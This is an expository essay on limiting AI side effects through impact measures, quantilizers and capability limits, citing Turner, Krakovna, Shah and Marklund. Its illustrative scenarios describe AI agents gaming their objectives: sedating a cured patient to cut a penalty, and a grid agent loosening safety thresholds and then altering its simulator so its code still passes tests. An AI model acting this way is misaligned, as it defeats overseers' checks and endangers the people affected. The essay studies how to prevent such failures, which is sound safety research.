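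Small effects that add up across agents are harder to prevent. Suppose 1,000 agents run separate factories on one river, and each takes 0.1% of the water. In each agent's inaction baseline, the other 999 carry on as before, so each agent changes the flow by only 0.1%. Together they leave the river dry. Adding an auxiliary goal about fish doesn't help. If the fish die once half the water is gone, they would die whether or not any one agent stopped, so no agent is penalized for their deaths.

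The remedy is to compare the world with one in which none of the agents is running. A company could do this for its own agents if it knew what they all did, but not for its competitors' agents. This objection therefore affects every impact measure calculated for one agent at a time, including all those described so far.

Turner acknowledged that limiting a single agent may do little to stop the world from gradually drifting in a bad direction. A commenter he quotes in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* thinks people would need low impact if they could build an AI that quickly transformed the world, had all agreed not to, and worried about doing so by accident. The commenter considers this situation unlikely. Even then, the arrangement would last only until one group set its penalty too low or dropped it.

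*four ways an impact measure could help alignment* answers this kind of criticism by arguing that impact penalties are meant to stop an AI from taking catastrophic actions, and that some critics fault them for not doing something else. That is a fair defence of the measures, but the river would still end up dry.

Osogami proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take without a person's involvement. If experience shows that sequences of T − 1 steps have very low risk, regulators could allow T steps. This rule doesn't require anyone to observe the state of the world, because an agent can observe its own actions. But a single step can have a large effect, as when one command started the clean-up script that deleted 55,550 files. A limit for each agent also doesn't restrict how many agents may run. Osogami notes that when several parties run the same agent, the chance that one copy finds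 a harmful loophole increases. If each copy had a 0.1% chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 copies found it would be about 63%.

### A cure without consequences

Suppose a hospital tells a system to cure a dying patient and otherwise leave the world as it would have been had the system done nothing. Once cured, the patient would return to work, spend money and perhaps have a child. Each of these is a difference from the inaction baseline, so the system can reduce its penalty by preventing them. It might keep her sedated or hide her recovery from her employer.

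Offsetting would mean undoing the cure, and a designer can discourage that by rewarding the system for each day the patient remains free of the disease. This reward doesn't solve the problem here, because the system would still receive it if the cured patient were sedated.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the system receives the penalty for all the predicted consequences of a treatment when it treats the patient. It therefore has no reason to interfere with her life afterwards, but it may choose a worse treatment. Suppose curing the disease gives a reward of 10. One drug restores her completely and adds 6 units of change, while another removes the disease but leaves her bedridden and adds 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the system scores 4 with the better drug and 9 with the worse one.

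A designer could exempt the consequences of curing the patient from the penalty, but then any harm the cure caused would also go unpenalized. It would be better to measure changes in the agent's abilities than changes in the world. A medical system can do about as much after a patient goes home as before, so it gains little by keeping her in bed.

Literal minimisation therefore defeats measures that count differences in the world, but mostly not those that count the agent's own abilities. The helper has the opposite effect. Adding the two kinds of penalty doesn't solve both problems, because the part that counts differences in the world would still reward the system for sedating the patient. Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who wants an agent to produce unplanned good effects needs information about which effects are good, as well as how large they are.

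### Measures that depend on the agent's own model

An impact measure can't be more accurate than the predictions and the description of the world it uses, and a capable agent is likely to produce both itself.

In an online discussion of Turner's work, Krakovna was most concerned that real-world measures would mostly reflect things people don't care about, such as heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. A random auxiliary goal would then mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting the agent to human senses would make it ignore these details, but this isn't safe because the agent might also miss poisonous gas in a room.

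Turner replied that he defines his measure over goals about the agent's actions and observations, not over states of the world. He expects almost any set of these goals to register a large gain in power, because power helps with nearly everything. This avoids having to decide which physical details matter, but it makes the measure depend on the agent's sensors. If a robot can already put any picture in front of its camera, it can achieve every goal about what the camera sees. Taking over the building wouldn't make it better at achieving those goals, so the measure would record no change.

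Osogami similarly objects that existing measures need observable states and have worked only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds. He has found little research on using them when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, as an agent on the internet normally does.

A strong optimiser may also find errors in the measure that a weak one never would. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, covers four forms of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. These forms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. The last is the adversarial form, where something actively works against the measure. If the adversary comes from the system's own optimisation, it won't appear until that optimisation is powerful, so a good result from a small agent in SafeLife is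 little evidence that a much more capable agent would avoid this failure.

The best reply is that capability also helps, because an agent with a better model of the world will foresee more of its side effects. The designer can also have a separate system calculate the penalty, as Overman and Bayati do with scores from overseers. Because they adjust the penalty during use, they can give formal guarantees on the rate of violations. Such a guarantee can cover only violations that show up in the scores. It also limits only their rate, so a target of 1% would allow ten violations in 1,000 decisions. That may be acceptable for misfiled emails but not for irreversible harm.

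Every impact measure depends on the model in this way, though some need more from it than others. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure requires a forecast of the whole world with and without the AI, while a penalty for entering a locked room requires only knowing where the agent is.

### Value-free, safe and useful at once

Rohin Shah doubted that an agent with Turner's penalty could do anything useful. He pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent could earn, would meet all but one of the conditions Turner had proposed for a good measure. He also imagined a case in which people accept one well-understood action but become slightly more likely to switch the agent off after any other. Every other action would then change the agent's abilities, so a strict penalty would rule them all out.

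Barnett quotes Shah's worry that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan, and still let the agent do useful things. An agent that never acts meets the first two conditions but isn't useful. An agent with a light, value-free penalty can be useful, but it can't tell a plant's poison from its oxygen. An agent that understands human values well might be safe and useful, but its designers would have had to solve the problem that impact measures were supposed to avoid.

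Shah said he found this hard to achieve, but he didn't claim to prove it impossible. Turner agreed that Shah's three conditions were about right, but argued that a measure doesn't have to separate good changes from bad ones if it can separate plans that need little power from plans that need a great deal. The chemical plant's agent might still poison the river, but it wouldn't take over the country. This lowers the standard from avoiding side effects to avoiding catastrophe, and it works only if that gap in power exists.

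Krakovna gave up a different condition, that the measure be independent of human values. She argued that this independence isn't important for its own sake, and that a measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a full account of what people want. Inferring from an unbroken vase that Alice wants it intact meets that standard, since it uses her values without asking her anything.

In the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor suspected that a working measure would need about as much human input as learning people's values, in which case designers could use the learned values directly, without the measure. The contributor called this more of an impression than a belief and couldn't rule out that a good method exists.

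In the same discussion, the user Vaniver argued that splitting a problem into parts helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. If people can't define harmful impact without first saying what they value, an impact measure doesn't give them a smaller problem to solve. Vaniver found impact measures more promising as a cognitive strategy, a habit of leaving things undisturbed. On this view, a well-meaning agent would have the habit anyway, and adding it to an agent with bad goals wouldn't make that agent well-meaning.

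The reply is that a habit of low impact can be useful before the agent's goals are right. If a low-impact agent turns out to have a bad goal, its failure leaves its designers able to correct the goal and try again. The measure only has to hold during the trial. Shah's conflict and Vaniver's argument therefore count against any measure meant to remove all harm without reference to values, but not against one that uses some human input or is meant only to keep mistakes correctable.

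### Choosing from the better options instead of the best

Besides penalising change, a designer can limit an agent through mild optimisation, which means having it pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed one example, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best one. The designer chooses a fraction q and supplies a base distribution, P(x), which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent employee, would choose option x. The quantilizer ranks the options by how well they do the task, keeps the top q of the base distribution and chooses among those options in proportion to P.

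Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives an exact formula in which options that tie at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to P. The quantilizer's probability of choosing any option, Q(x), then satisfies

Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q

If c(x) is the harm an option does, and no harm is negative, multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all the options gives

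expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base distribution) / q

To see how the bound works, suppose an employee asked to free disk space is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which free amounts spread evenly between 0 and 200 gigabytes. Two of the plans destroy other people's data, a harm of 100, and the designer doesn't know which two. The employee's expected harm is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. The worst case for the quantilizer is that the two destructive plans free the most space.

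| q | Plans it chooses from | Average space freed | Highest chance of a destructive plan | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 GB | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 190 GB | 2% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 199 GB | 20% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 200 GB | 100% | 200 |

Most of the benefit comes from moving to the top tenth. After that, the agent gains a few gigabytes while the possible harm grows tenfold at each step. An ordinary optimiser corresponds to the last row, where the bound is higher than the harm any plan could do and so gives no protection.

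The bound covers harms that nobody listed, and it needs no baseline or deviation measure. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is probably safe even though nobody has checked it. If employees almost never build uncontrollable helpers, a quantilizer will seldom build one either.

The protection comes entirely from the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. A record of what employees do would contain few examples of tasks that no employee can perform, which are the tasks people would most want a superhuman agent for. The bound also weakens as steps accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole 20-step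 plan at once brings the limit back to a factor of 10, but that requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges that limiting the amount of optimisation would not be a worthwhile safeguard, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including harmless planning. It is more positive about limiting how far ahead an agent plans. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents learned from short-term results and from approval of their actions, and so avoided multi-step cheating strategies.

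### Limits on capability

A designer can also limit the agent's capability directly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes but not actions leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe.

In the model, the designer has a true reward, r*, but gives the agent a proxy, r̂, because the true one is too complex to write down. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare this policy's performance with two reference levels.

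- V₀ is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by a random neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- V̄ is the best result to expect when a capable agent maximises a reward that has nothing to do with the true one. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition, so they take this value to be close to zero.

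They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between these levels. To keep the agent at or above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

bits of information about the true reward. D measures how far apart two probabilities are, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result when the agent pursues the arbitrary reward. For any given outcome, one can ask how likely a capable agent would be to bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest such probability. When p is small, the proxy has to identify a long list of safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

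For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of the agent's future observations. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends heavily on these estimates. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the formula gives about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, an amount of data a large company could collect.

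The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same value. They argue that the proxy may still need just as much information, because the outcomes in a group may be attainable or unattainable together. But if people's values depend on a few broad features that an agent can nearly always secure, such as whether the lights stay on, p would be close to 1 and the proxy would need far less information. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

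One example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. The designers could correct this fault once they knew about it, but couldn't list every such fault in advance.

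A limited agent can do better. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, for an agent that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from a harmless reference policy)

where λ is the strength of optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a result better than V₀. The one condition is that some policies that look equally good without information must sometimes differ in true value. Companies already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop the training early. A quantilizer is another way of staying close to a reference policy, though it caps how much more likely each option can become and Goldilocks' Law uses an average distance.

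Goldilocks' Law shows only that a good λ exists. It doesn't guarantee a large improvement or provide a way to find that λ, so the designer has to search for it, as with a penalty weight. Limiting capability also limits what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective during use, by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from feedback. The theorem doesn't cover such updates, because it assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

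For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out every impact measure. A penalty for departing from the inaction baseline depends on what would happen in this particular environment if the agent did nothing, which no fixed score of outcomes can include. A heavy enough penalty keeps the agent close to that baseline without the designer having to describe it. As the designer lowers the penalty to get more work out of the agent, the proxy has more influence on its actions, and the danger described by the theorem returns.
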